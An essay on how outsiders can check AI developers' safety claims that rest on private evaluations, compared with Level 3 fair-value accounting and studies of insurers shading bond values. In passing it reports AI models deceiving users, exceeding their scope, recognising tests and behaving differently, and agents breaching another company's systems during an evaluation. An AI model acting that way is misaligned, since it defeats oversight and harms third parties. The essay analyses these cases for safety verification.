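# Verifying AI developers' safety claims that rest on internal measurements outsiders cannot see

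## What do developers' safety claims rest on?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety claims about them. A safety claim is a statement that a model, or the developer's own use of a model, poses no more than a stated level of risk. The risks are usually severe, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model that acts against the people running it. Regulators, customers and insurers want to rely on these claims, but much of the evidence comes from internal evaluations, which are tests, surveys and monitoring exercises that a developer runs on its own models or practices. Outsiders often cannot repeat them because they lack the model version, the test questions, the logs or the people involved. Auditors have dealt with a similar difficulty for longer, because they have to judge the values that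 banks and funds report for assets that have no market price.

### Where developers make their claims

A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one following the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. A framework typically names the capabilities the company is concerned about, the thresholds at which it will add protections, and who makes the decisions. Anthropic wrote the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 around if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would put stricter safeguards around it. California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to such frameworks.

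The frameworks leave companies considerable discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover written commitments, not conduct, so a low score does not show that a company is careless. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the study. But when a developer claims that a model falls below a threshold, that developer usually wrote the threshold and decides what its words mean.

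A system card accompanies a model's release and gives the results of tests on that model. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer states how much catastrophic risk it thinks its models pose, and why. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with some redactions. Its risk reports cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, and assess a model's abilities together with the protections around it.

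A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list the usual arguments: that the model lacks the dangerous ability (inability), that protections would prevent harm even if the model had it (control), or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* uses all three. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic concedes that its best model has high levels of relevant knowledge and relies on its safeguards. For sabotage by the model itself, it argues partly that the model has no coherent dangerous goals. For automated research, it relies on inability alone.

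### One claim taken apart

The claim about automated research and development is short enough to serve as an example. Anthropic worries that AI could come to do most of the work of advancing technical fields, quickly enough to upset the balance of power between nations. If the AI also had dangerous goals, people might lose control of events altogether.

Anthropic concludes that the risk of a catastrophe by this route is "very low". It gives this rating both to the risk its own models add to that from other developers' systems, and to the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. It does not quantify "very low", and acknowledges that it has no internal consensus on how likely the feared impacts are.

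Anthropic argues that the danger depends on a model being able to automate all the work that research in key fields requires, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, is not close to being able to do so. It uses AI research as a proxy for the other fields, such as energy and robotics, because it understands AI research best. Anthropic's other models have weaker general abilities, so the same reasoning covers them.

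The evidence has five parts:

- the model's score on the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software engineering tasks;
- results on an internal set of tasks in which the model improves machine-learning code and trains small models;
- results on a second internal set, built from scaled-down versions of research projects like Anthropic's own;
- a survey of Anthropic's technical staff about whether the model could replace a junior researcher;
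- charts of how fast successive models have improved, which Anthropic watches for signs of acceleration.

An outsider with ordinary paid access to Claude Opus 4.6 could try running it on the SWE-bench tasks. Everything else on the list depends on test items, people or records inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges that some of this evidence is weak. It has low confidence in the charts and finds it increasingly hard to show with concrete tests how far the model is from full automation.

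### The kinds of evidence, and what it would take to repeat them

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but their results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. A poor score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. To replicate a result independently, outsiders therefore need the exact model version, the test items, the scoring rules and an account of the elicitation. For tests on dangerous subjects, they also need a version of the model without safeguards, because the safeguards make the public version refuse the questions. To give the model extra training, they need its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds) or a developer willing to do the training for them. If the developer has not released the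 model, outsiders cannot test it unless the developer gives them access.

Safeguard tests measure how well the protections around a model work. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse to do. Anthropic uses a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who find flaws, to test the classifiers that screen its models' conversations for weapons content. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, resists jailbreaks much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It based this claim on offline tests and on attacks by testers inside and outside the company. Public access helps outsiders check safeguard claims more than other safety claims, because anyone can attack a product that is on sale. But to reproduce a developer's own figure, an outsider needs the same collection of attacks and permission to use them without losing their account.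 Access to a version without safeguards also helps, because an attack on the protected model may fail only because the model is incapable of producing anything useful.

Alignment tests measure whether a model tends to deceive users, work against them or exceed its instructions when it has the choice. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool, and reported about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior as with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). To repeat that comparison, an outsider would need both models, the tasks, the transcripts and the procedure for flagging behavior. The ratio alone is also weak evidence because it doesn't show how many flags there were. A fall from 2,000 flags to 1,000 would call for a different reaction than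 a fall from ten to five, though both are halvings.

Alignment tests are also weakened by evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, because it can change how the model behaves. Anthropic's case on sabotage therefore includes a separate argument that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment. This argument is partly supported by interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings. To check this argument, an outsider would need full transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, and access to the weights.

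Staff surveys draw on the experience of people who use a model all day on real work, which no set of test questions captures. To check survey results, an outsider would need the questionnaire, the individual answers and a chance to speak with the respondents, preferably without their managers present. Developers can also monitor this internal use through logs. Anthropic runs automatic checks on its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding tool, and on the code changes they propose. OpenAI monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The logs contain unreleased research, product plans and employees' messages. They record past use that nobody can replicate, so an outside reviewer can at most re-examine them, with no easy way of knowing whether they are complete.

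### Why developers keep results private

Some of the material is dangerous to publish. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains questions and model answers that would help someone build one. Tests also become less useful if their questions and answers reach the public internet, because later models may train on them and score higher without any change in underlying ability. A detailed account of how a company screens conversations or guards its weights would help people get past those defenses. Companies also have a more ordinary reason to withhold material, which is to protect trade secrets, since internal research tasks show what a company is working on and how.

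Anthropic says it may redact material for legal compliance or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and that it aims to redact as little as it can. In the February report, it labeled one deletion in the discussion of sabotage as protecting intellectual property, and it removed an entire appendix, including its title.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for far deeper outside scrutiny of developers but accept that many safety-relevant details are "legitimately confidential". They point out that developers already withhold their detailed scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to prevent misuse. They expect private information to matter more over time, in part because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use or give only selected customers access to versions with fewer guardrails.

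Each of these is a reason not to publish material, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a vetted reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers on such terms, and Anthropic's own policy anticipates giving reviewers unredacted or minimally redacted access to its risk reports. Every extra person who sees a weapons-related test or a security plan still adds some risk. Readers of a redacted report, however, cannot tell whether a blank passage hides a recipe, a trade secret or an embarrassing result, so a developer could withhold an embarrassing result and appear to have a good reason.

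### Three questions inside the word "verification"

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and give as an example a figure for the computing power that went into training a model. With a figure like that the meaning is clear enough. A safety claim has layers, and a person who asks for it to be verified may want an answer to any of these questions:

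- Did the developer make the measurement as described?
- Does the measurement support the conclusion?
- Is the conclusion true?

In the case of automated research, the measurement question is whether Anthropic ran its research tasks on Claude Opus 4.6, obtained the scores it reported and asked its staff what it says it asked. A reviewer with the logs and the test files could settle most of this. Whether the measurements support the safety claim is a matter of judgement. Someone could accept every number and still doubt that AI research is a fair stand-in for work on energy or weapons, or that a model which cannot replace a junior researcher poses very little danger. Checking the logs again would not remove that doubt, but it helps to have the full argument, the results the developer left out, and enough expertise to think of other explanations.

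A developer can measure honestly and reason sensibly and still reach a false conclusion, for example because its testers missed an ability that a cleverer prompt would have brought out. A sloppy report can also reach a correct conclusion by luck. Mistakes about the risk of rare disasters can go unnoticed for years. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 5%, which few people would call very low, there would still be a 95% chance of a year without one. Anthropic concedes that the science of model evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers" about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

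Public documents do not fully answer even the first two questions. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, shows whether its result holds more generally, or makes clear whether a company softened or withheld bad news. Leaving out a bad result is especially problematic because the published measurements can all be accurate and still mislead as a set.

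### A result that stopped a release

Internal evaluations sometimes go against the developer's commercial interest. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it told users about its work, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model showed higher levels of deception than its predecessor. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain's remarks concerned two evaluations on which the new model did worse than the old one.

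The decision is some evidence that the tests have consequences inside OpenAI. Holding back a finished model costs money and gives competitors time, and a company has little reason to invent a failure of this kind. Still, a reputation for caution could have been useful to OpenAI at the time. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as the industry faced growing pressure to answer for misuse of its models. But OpenAI confirmed the decision only after a newspaper reported it, which makes a publicity stunt somewhat less likely.

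None of this lets an outsider check the result. Jain's quoted remarks describe the shortfall without scores, and the public never received the model. People outside OpenAI cannot tell how far it fell below the bar, whether the company had fixed the bar before seeing the results, or whether models already on sale would have passed the same tests. When a developer releases a model that passed its safety tests, the pass is informative only if unsafe models would tend to fail. To judge that, an outsider would want to know how many models and versions the developer has tested, how many failed, and what it changed before testing them again, but those records are also inside the company.

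## What is a Level 3 valuation, and how close is the comparison?

Banks, insurers and investment funds report many of their assets at fair value, which is the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale on the reporting date. In an orderly sale, the seller is not forced to sell and has had the usual time to find buyers. For shares in a large listed company, the firm can look up the price on an exchange. Other assets rarely or never trade, so the firm has to estimate what a buyer would pay. A Level 3 valuation is an estimate that depends heavily on assumptions for which there is no market data.

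### The three levels

The levels come from an American accounting standard, SFAS 157, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued in September 2006. Earlier American rules had defined fair value in different ways and scattered the guidance over many documents. The standard is now Topic 820 in the *U.S. GAAP Codification of Accounting Standards*. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the rules for much of the rest of the world, circulated the American text for comment in the IASB's *Fair Value Measurements Part 2* (2006). Its own rules are now in the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement*, or IFRS 13, which has almost the same definition of fair value and the same three levels:

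- Level 1 inputs are prices quoted in an active market for an identical asset. With narrow exceptions, a firm must use such a price without adjusting it.
- Level 2 inputs are other observable data, such as the price of a similar asset, a quoted price from a market with little trading, or an interest rate.
- Level 3 inputs are unobservable. SFAS 157 describes them as the firm's "own assumptions about the assumptions market participants would use".

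The levels rank a valuation's inputs, not its method, so the same formula can produce a Level 2 value for one asset and a Level 3 value for another. When a valuation mixes inputs, the lowest-ranked input that significantly affects the result sets the level for the whole valuation. If a firm takes a market price and adjusts it heavily based on its own guess, the result is Level 3.

This also applies to prices that firms buy from outside suppliers. In January 2015 the committee that interprets the international standards concluded, in a decision reproduced with IFRS 13, that the level of such a price depends on the inputs the supplier used.

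### Who makes the choices

The firm that owns the asset chooses the valuation method and the inputs. It also judges which inputs are significant, which determines the valuation's level. Auditors check the work, but they start from the firm's estimate.

IFRS 13 limits this discretion. A firm must use as much relevant observable data as it can and apply its methods consistently. It may change a method only if the new result represents fair value at least as well. For unobservable inputs, it may start with its own data but must adjust them if reasonably available information shows that other buyers would use different figures. It "need not undertake exhaustive efforts" to find out what figures those buyers would use.

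### A loan that never trades

Suppose a fund owns a loan that never trades and will make a single payment of $100 million in five years. The fund values the loan by estimating what a buyer would pay today, given the yearly return the buyer would demand. If that return, called the discount rate, is *r*, the value in millions of dollars is 100 / (1 + *r*)^5. Raising the assumed rate from 10% to 12% lowers the value from $62.1 million to $56.7 million, a drop of about 9%.

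The rate has to compensate the buyer for waiting and for the chance that the borrower won't pay. The fund may know a lot about the borrower, but it has no market price from which to work out the right rate. If a similar loan had just been sold, the fund could calculate the rate from that loan's price. IFRS 13 gives an example in which an asset due to pay 1,200 in a year sells for 1,083, a return of 10.8%. At that return, a comparable asset due to pay 800 in a year is worth 722. A rate found this way is observable, so the valuation could count as Level 2.

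The price the fund paid also helps. If that price was fair, the fund must calibrate its method, which means setting the unobservable inputs so that the method gives that price on the first day. A fund that paid $62.1 million therefore starts with a rate of 10%. A year later, with four years left, the loan is worth $68.3 million at 10%, and the fund reports a gain of $6.2 million. If the fund decides that buyers now want 12%, the loan is worth $63.6 million and the gain is only $1.5 million. The fund's profit for the year depends on that decision, even though the borrower has paid nothing and nobody has bought or sold the loan. A manager whose bonus depends on profit has a reason to prefer 10%, and researchers have studied how often firms choose inputs for that reason.

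### The same parts in a safety claim

A developer's safety claim has parts that correspond roughly to those of the loan valuation.

| Valuing the loan | Making a safety claim |
|---|---|
| The value the fund reports | The level of risk the developer reports |
| The discounting formula | The test design, including which tasks stand in for the danger |
| The discount rate | The elicitation effort, and the judgement about where a threshold lies |
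| The classification as Level 1, 2 or 3 | The developer's description of how strong its evidence is |
| What the borrower eventually pays | What the model turns out to do |

Elicitation effort closely resembles the discount rate. A model might complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks when testers give it one attempt at each, and 45% when they give it ten attempts and better tools. A developer that reports only the 20% has made an accurate measurement, but outsiders can't judge the figure without knowing how hard the testers tried. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, an online post, argues that developers underestimate their models' abilities by eliciting too little, and that they share too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

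The comparison fits thresholds less well. A fund reports a value and its investors decide whether they are happy with it, whereas a developer often both reports a score and decides what score would count as dangerous. Choosing the threshold involves deciding how much risk other people should bear, which no measurement can settle. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *The Standards Metaphor*, warn more generally that borrowing the language of standards for AI evaluation can obscure important policy decisions.

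A firm has to publish the level of each class of assets and give extra detail about Level 3. The most obvious difference in AI is that developers have no common scale of this kind, although the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, acknowledges in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that evaluations vary greatly in the strength of the evidence they can provide. When Anthropic admitted to low confidence in its charts of model progress, it used its own words, so readers cannot compare that admission with anything in another company's report. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that effective regulation requires developers to make the assumptions behind their evaluations explicit, which is close to what accountants already ask of firms with Level 3 assets.

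### Sorting four kinds of evidence

Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified comes closest to Level 1, since outsiders can run the same public tasks. The fit is still poor, because an outsider using different tools may get a different score. A larger problem is that the score is only one input to a claim about catastrophic risk, unlike a quoted share price, which is itself the fair value.

A claim that a product on sale resists jailbreaks is roughly Level 2. Outsiders can attack the same product, but they lack the developer's own collection of attacks, so their results are like the price of a similar asset. One successful attack can refute a strong claim, but a hundred failed attacks may show only that the attackers were not good enough. Brundage and colleagues make this point about penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its systems. Experts simulating an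 attack by a hostile state may fail where the state itself would succeed. The comparison is also weaker because developers can change their safeguards at any time, whereas a market price is tied to a date.

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon belong in Level 3, because both the questions and the unprotected version of the model are private. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long virology tasks developed with SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. Under the reasoning of the 2015 decision on outside prices, SecureBio's help with the questions doesn't make the result observable. Tests by a government body are harder to place. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that independent evaluations give a fuller picture of a model than its developer may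 find alone. SFAS 157 defines observable inputs as those based on market data from sources independent of the firm. A result from the institute's own tests would meet the independence half of that definition, but the public would still have to trust the institute's account of it.

A staff survey about whether a model can replace a junior researcher is clearly Level 3. It is harder to recheck than the loan. An auditor can revalue the loan years later from the same documents, but nobody can repeat the survey once the staff have moved on to a newer model and forgotten the details of working with the old one.

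If the lowest significant input sets the level, Anthropic's whole claim about automated research is Level 3, even though it includes a public benchmark. Nearly all the most important claims would be Level 3 too, whereas in finance Level 3 is the exception. The scale therefore needs finer steps within Level 3, and the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose could supply some of them. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks with a model and takes the company's statements largely on trust. At the next, the auditor spends months and repeats a sample of the internal evaluations. The two highest levels involve continuous access and were not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. These levels grade the outside check rather than the evidence, and a higher number means more confidence, the reverse of the accounting scale.

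### Earlier comparisons with finance

Several writers have compared AI oversight with finance, but mostly with accounting rules, audits or bank capital rather than the valuation of a single hard-to-price asset. In *One Year Later*, O'Reilly (2025) proposes "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles" modeled on American accounting principles. O'Reilly recounts that after the crash of 1929, accountants standardized practices that businesses had developed over centuries, and Congress then required companies to report truthfully in a standard format but left the details to the accountants. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to financial statements, and safety and security measures to internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. They also take warnings from finance, such as the case of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, which paid its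 auditor about as much for consulting ($27 million) as for auditing ($25 million).

*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* compares a proposed AI law with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law passed after the Enron scandal. Under both, management defines the controls and an auditor attests to them. According to the post, such checks drift towards box-ticking unless the law sets a minimum standard.

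*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* compares the oversight of advanced AI to bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators examined institutions one at a time and could miss risks building up across the sector. *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, a post by a former bank trader, proposes that developers hold capital in reserve, as banks do, with the largest reserves for powerful models whose reasoning nobody can verify. A commenter objected that banks hold capital against financial losses, while people who worry about AI mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. The former trader agreed that those risks matter more, but defended the proposal on the grounds that policymakers can control money.

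### Where the comparison is weak

In year five the borrower either pays the $100 million or doesn't. A single default would not prove that 10% was the wrong rate, since even a good loan can fail, but a fund with hundreds of loans builds a record that outsiders can compare with its estimates. Safety claims have no set date on which outsiders can compare them with an outcome.

Some outcomes do become visible. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The measurement itself harmed another company, whereas valuing a loan doesn't carry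 a comparable danger, although relying on a bad valuation can. Investors in a fund with inflated values mostly lose their own money, but people harmed by a dangerous model may never have dealt with its developer. The difference is one of degree, since 2008 showed that the damage from bad valuations can spread well beyond investors.

Finance also offers more points of comparison at any one time. Several funds may hold parts of the same loan, and if one values it at 95 cents on the dollar and another at 70, an auditor knows to question those valuations. But usually only one company holds the weights of a leading commercial model. Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because anyone with enough computing power can examine them.

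Valuation errors can also all be measured in money. The $5.4 million gap between the two values of the loan is trivial for a large bank but serious for a small fund. Auditors use such comparisons to judge materiality, the size of error that would change a reader's decision. Catastrophic risk has no agreed unit, so Anthropic's "very low" cannot be compared with another developer's "acceptable". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had become more complete but sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

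Accountants have had decades to settle their rules, and executives and auditors can face legal penalties for false accounts. AI developers' legal duties and reporting standards are recent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that was then in its first version. In its foreword to the reposted essay, a year after it began, O'Reilly's disclosure project acknowledged that "we didn't get very far initially" because there was no standard language. Valuing a loan also involves nothing like evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested.

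### Where AI is easier to check

A developer can copy a model exactly, so ten reviewers could test the same version in the same week, each with their own prompts and tools. They could also repeat each test many times to see how much of a score was luck. A fund can't check a loan's value this way because it can't sell the same loan to ten buyers to see what each would pay.

A loan that never trades has no market price, and the fund could not produce one by being more open. By contrast, many AI measurements are unobservable only because the developer has not let anyone else make them, though staff surveys and logs of past use are exceptions. In those cases, a regulator or a contract could change the developer's access policy, but giving outsiders access to a model carries real security risks.

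### What to borrow from accounting

The rule about the lowest significant input should carry over to safety claims, because it stops a developer from presenting a claim as well supported because of one public benchmark. The rule about outside prices should carry over too, because a respected evaluator's report adds much less than the evaluator's reputation suggests if it relied on the developer's own scores and a few days of limited access.

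IFRS 13 also requires firms to state how the value of Level 3 financial assets would change under other reasonable assumptions, if the change would be significant. A developer could do the same for elicitation by publishing scores for one attempt, ten attempts and a hundred. If it changed a test between models, it could give the reason, as firms must when they change a valuation method. Developers could also do something like calibration by applying a test to an older model whose abilities users have since explored, and checking whether the test would have predicted what those users found.

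Other parts of the accounting approach would do harm if applied to safety claims. Fair value depends on what buyers would assume, so if every buyer would demand a 12% return, 12% is the right discount rate even if they are all too pessimistic. Developers' assumptions don't change how dangerous a model is. If they all stop trying to elicit a model's abilities at the same point, they may all miss the same one, so common industry practice is a poor test of whether a developer has tried hard enough.

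An accountant with a range of plausible values looks for the most representative point in it. A safety claim sets a ceiling on risk, so a reviewer should care most about the worst values in the range. For the same reason, allowing accountants to stop short of exhaustive efforts is sensible when they value a loan, but it is a poor guide to how hard a developer should look for an ability that could kill many people.

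## Do firms shade values that only they can compute?

Some American insurers and banks have reported values biased in their own favor, mostly when they were short of capital, the excess of assets over debts that regulators require them to keep. In ordinary years this bias is small on average, and much smaller than the differences between firms' figures, but it was large during the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers have also found cases where a firm's private estimate was better than any available from the market.

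These patterns were hard to find because nobody knows the true price of a bond that rarely trades. Insurers provide the best evidence because state regulators make them list every bond they own, with its fair value and the source of that value.

### Comparing owners of the same bond

Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova (2018), in *Strategic estimation of asset fair values*, compared each American insurer's value for a security with the consensus, which is the value that the largest number of the security's owners reported (the mode). They use "fair value inflation" to mean the difference between an insurer's own value and the consensus.

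Suppose ten insurers own the same bond at the end of the year. Six report a value of 92 per 100 of face value, two report 91, one reports 94 and one reports 97. The mode is 92, so the inflation for the insurer reporting 97 is 5. The average would be a worse benchmark because the outlier itself would raise it to 92.5.

All ten insurers own a claim on the same payments from the same borrower on the same date, so the bond itself cannot explain the difference. This avoids the main problem with simpler comparisons, which is that a firm reporting high values may just own better assets. The two remaining explanations are honest disagreement and shading, and a single figure of 97 is consistent with both. Many thousands of bonds can help distinguish them. Honest errors should fall both above and below the consensus, and their direction should not depend on how badly the insurer needs capital. If insurers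 shade, their values should tend to be too high, especially where they choose the inputs themselves and have most to gain.

The owners could also all be wrong together. According to *Fair Value Opinion Shopping or Unbiased Reporting?*, a later paper that uses the same method, Hanley and colleagues checked this using corporate bonds for which they had sale prices. They found that the mode of the owners' values did not differ significantly from what large investors paid at the end of the year. The check covers only bonds that traded, which are easier to value.

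Between 2012 and 2014, insurers estimated the values of about 5.6% of their bonds and similar securities themselves and took the rest from outside sources. Their own estimates were higher, whichever fair-value level they assigned to the security. Values were also more inflated when an insurer classified a security as Level 3 although the consensus was Level 2, and insurers were more likely to have estimated the values in those cases themselves.

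Hanley and colleagues also found that insurers with stronger reasons to look financially healthy were more likely to estimate values themselves, and that this raised the inflation of their portfolios as a whole. The earlier results could have an innocent explanation, that an insurer estimates a value itself because it knows something good about the borrower. That would not explain this pattern, because needing capital does not give an insurer better information about a borrower.

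They also found that publicly traded insurers that inflated values they had estimated themselves tended to report Level 2 inputs, which may have made the inflation harder to spot. A Level 3 label is therefore a useful warning, but the lack of one offers little reassurance. The same would be true if regulators asked AI developers to grade the strength of their own evidence, because a developer with a result to hide could inflate the grade too.

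### Small on average, large for single bonds

*Auditing the Fair Values of Investment Securities* (Hogan, Stein and Stuber, 2020) applied the consensus method to property and casualty insurers, using about 1.32 million holdings from 2012 to 2018, all in securities with at least five owners. On average, insurers reported values above the consensus by 0.5% of face value, or $50 million for an insurer holding bonds with a face value of $10 billion.

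Much larger errors mostly cancel out in that average. Insurers' values that were above the consensus exceeded it by an average of 16.2%, and those below it were lower by an average of 16.8%. About a quarter of the holdings matched the consensus exactly, while 34.6% differed by more than 5%, which Hogan and colleagues consider enough to deserve an auditor's attention. So a regulator who found one insurer's value far above everyone else's would have little basis for accusing it of shading, since nearly as many values are far below.

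The upward bias is clearer when the errors are sorted by how the insurer reached the value. Among overvalued securities, the excess was larger when the insurer had priced the security itself, by about 80% of the average excess. It was also larger when the insurer had assigned a level other than the usual Level 2, by 69% of the average.

Outside prices do not fully solve the problem, because insurers choose who supplies them. Pricing services often give different quotes for a bond that seldom trades, and an insurer can pick the service whose quote suits it best, a practice called fair value opinion shopping. *Fair Value Opinion Shopping or Unbiased Reporting?* examined about 632,000 yearly holdings from 2014 to 2017 and found that insurers had changed the price source for 12.4% of them. An honest insurer should change sources to get closer to the consensus, raising a value that was too low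 and lowering one that was too high. The decreases mostly fit this pattern, but the increases fit it only in part, and insurers were less likely to correct a value that was too high than one that was too low.

Koo, Sivaramakrishnan and Zhao concluded in a later version of the study that both motives exist but that shopping tends to prevail. According to CUHK Business School's *How insurers inflate bond values to mask underperformance*, they found more shopping among insurers with little capital and among bonds that rarely trade. Insurers also switched sources for whole groups of bonds at once, which makes the choice less obvious to regulators and auditors.

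### Life insurers in the 2008 crisis

Life insurers carry most of their bonds on their books at roughly what they paid. If a bond's fair value falls well below that figure and the cause looks permanent, the insurer must write the bond down, which reduces its capital. In 2008 values fell sharply, and an insurer able to report a somewhat higher fair value could avoid a write-down.

In *Internal Models, Make Believe Prices, and Bond Market Cornering*, Sen and Sharma (2020) studied 19,259 corporate bonds owned by 350 insurance groups. Insurers valued about 40% of these bonds with their own models and the rest using prices from trades, brokers or pricing services. Sen and Sharma converted each reported value into a credit spread, the extra yearly return that a bond offers over a government bond, so a higher value means a lower spread.

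In most years the two groups of bonds had similar spreads. In 2008 spreads jumped by about 7.3 percentage points, but the jump was 2.2 points smaller for the bonds that insurers valued with their own models. The price difference was about $8 per $100 of face value.

A weakness of this first comparison is that it compares different bonds. When Sen and Sharma compared only bonds from the same issuer, the difference shrank from 2.2 points to about 0.4. They take this to mean that an insurer has less room to shade when a sister bond has a market price. But a skeptic could say that most of the original difference came from the issuers rather than the insurers. Market prices in 2008 may also have been too low because few buyers were left, in which case an honestly built model would have given higher values.

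Their second test avoids both objections by comparing insurers that own the same bond but bought it at different prices. In their example, Insurer A paid $70 for a bond and Insurer B paid $80. The bond traded at $90 in 2007 and fell to $60 in 2008. An honest valuation is $60 for both. To avoid a write-down, A has to report a value close to $70 and B a value close to $80. The purchase price doesn't affect what the bond is worth now, so it should not predict the values that honest insurers report.

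Among insurers that used their own models, each extra percentage point of spread at purchase went with a reported spread 0.3 points higher in 2008. Sen and Sharma found no such link among insurers that relied on outside prices, or in years other than 2008 and 2009, when insurers were under strain. The link was strongest among the insurers with the least capital. When some owners of a bond used models and others used outside prices, the weakly capitalized model users reported spreads about 1.2 points lower.

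*Discussion of Sen and Sharma (2020)* (2021) raises the question of whether this is misreporting or bad modeling. A model that starts from the purchase price and adjusts too slowly would also leave a trace of that price. But the trace should then appear in calm years too, and it doesn't. Sen and Sharma also checked whether insurers were repeating the previous year's values, and most were not. Shading is the better explanation, although insurers with little capital may also have had worse modelers.

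Sen and Sharma estimate that honest values would have cut the industry's capital by a further $9 billion to $18 billion, or 3% to 5%. Insurers reported an 11% fall in capital for the year, and on these estimates the true fall was 14% to 16%. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because when outside prices for a bond differed, Sen and Sharma took the lowest as the true value, since insurers tend to look for the highest quote.

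### What investors pay for Level 3 assets

Investors who suspect shading should pay less for a bank's shares when more of its assets are in Level 3. Song, Thomas and Yi (2010) and Goh and colleagues (2015) both found that investors do value a dollar of reported Level 3 assets less than a dollar of Level 1 or Level 2 assets.

Investors may apply the discount because they suspect managers of shading values, or simply because they dislike uncertain values. *Does Managerial Opportunism Explain the Differential Pricing of Level 3 Fair Value* (Robinson, Valencia and Smith, 2018) described the evidence as mixed. Song and colleagues found a smaller discount at firms with stronger corporate governance, which suggests that investors worry about managers' conduct. Goh and colleagues looked for an extra discount at banks that had reported gains on Level 3 assets, where shading seems most likely, and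 did not find one.

Robinson and colleagues narrowed the search to banks with a particular reason to shade. Regulators watch a bank's Tier 1 ratio, which compares its core capital with its assets weighted for risk. Most banks keep this ratio well above the legal minimum, so they estimated a target for each of 266 American bank holding companies and picked out those whose ratio was just above or below it. These banks reported larger gains, or smaller losses, on their Level 3 assets. Investors also applied an extra discount to these banks' Level 3 assets, so at least part of the discount seems to reflect suspicion. Banks do not publish their targets, so the estimates will have put some banks in the wrong group.

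Firms sometimes gain from reporting a lower value. Fiechter and Meyer (2009), cited by Robinson and colleagues, found signs of "big-bath" behavior, in which a bank already having a bad year reports especially large losses so that later years look better. A reviewer who checks only for overstated values would miss this.

### Risk estimates that banks report to regulators

A bank's estimate of how risky its loans are resembles a safety claim more closely than a bond price does. The bank produces the estimate with its own model, mainly for a regulator, and a lower estimate reduces the capital it needs. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, regulators may allow a large bank to estimate for itself how likely each borrower is to default. This estimate feeds into a risk weight, which determines the capital requirement. At a requirement of 8%, a $100 million loan needs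 $8 million of capital if its risk weight is 100%, but only $4 million if the bank's model lowers the weight to 50%.

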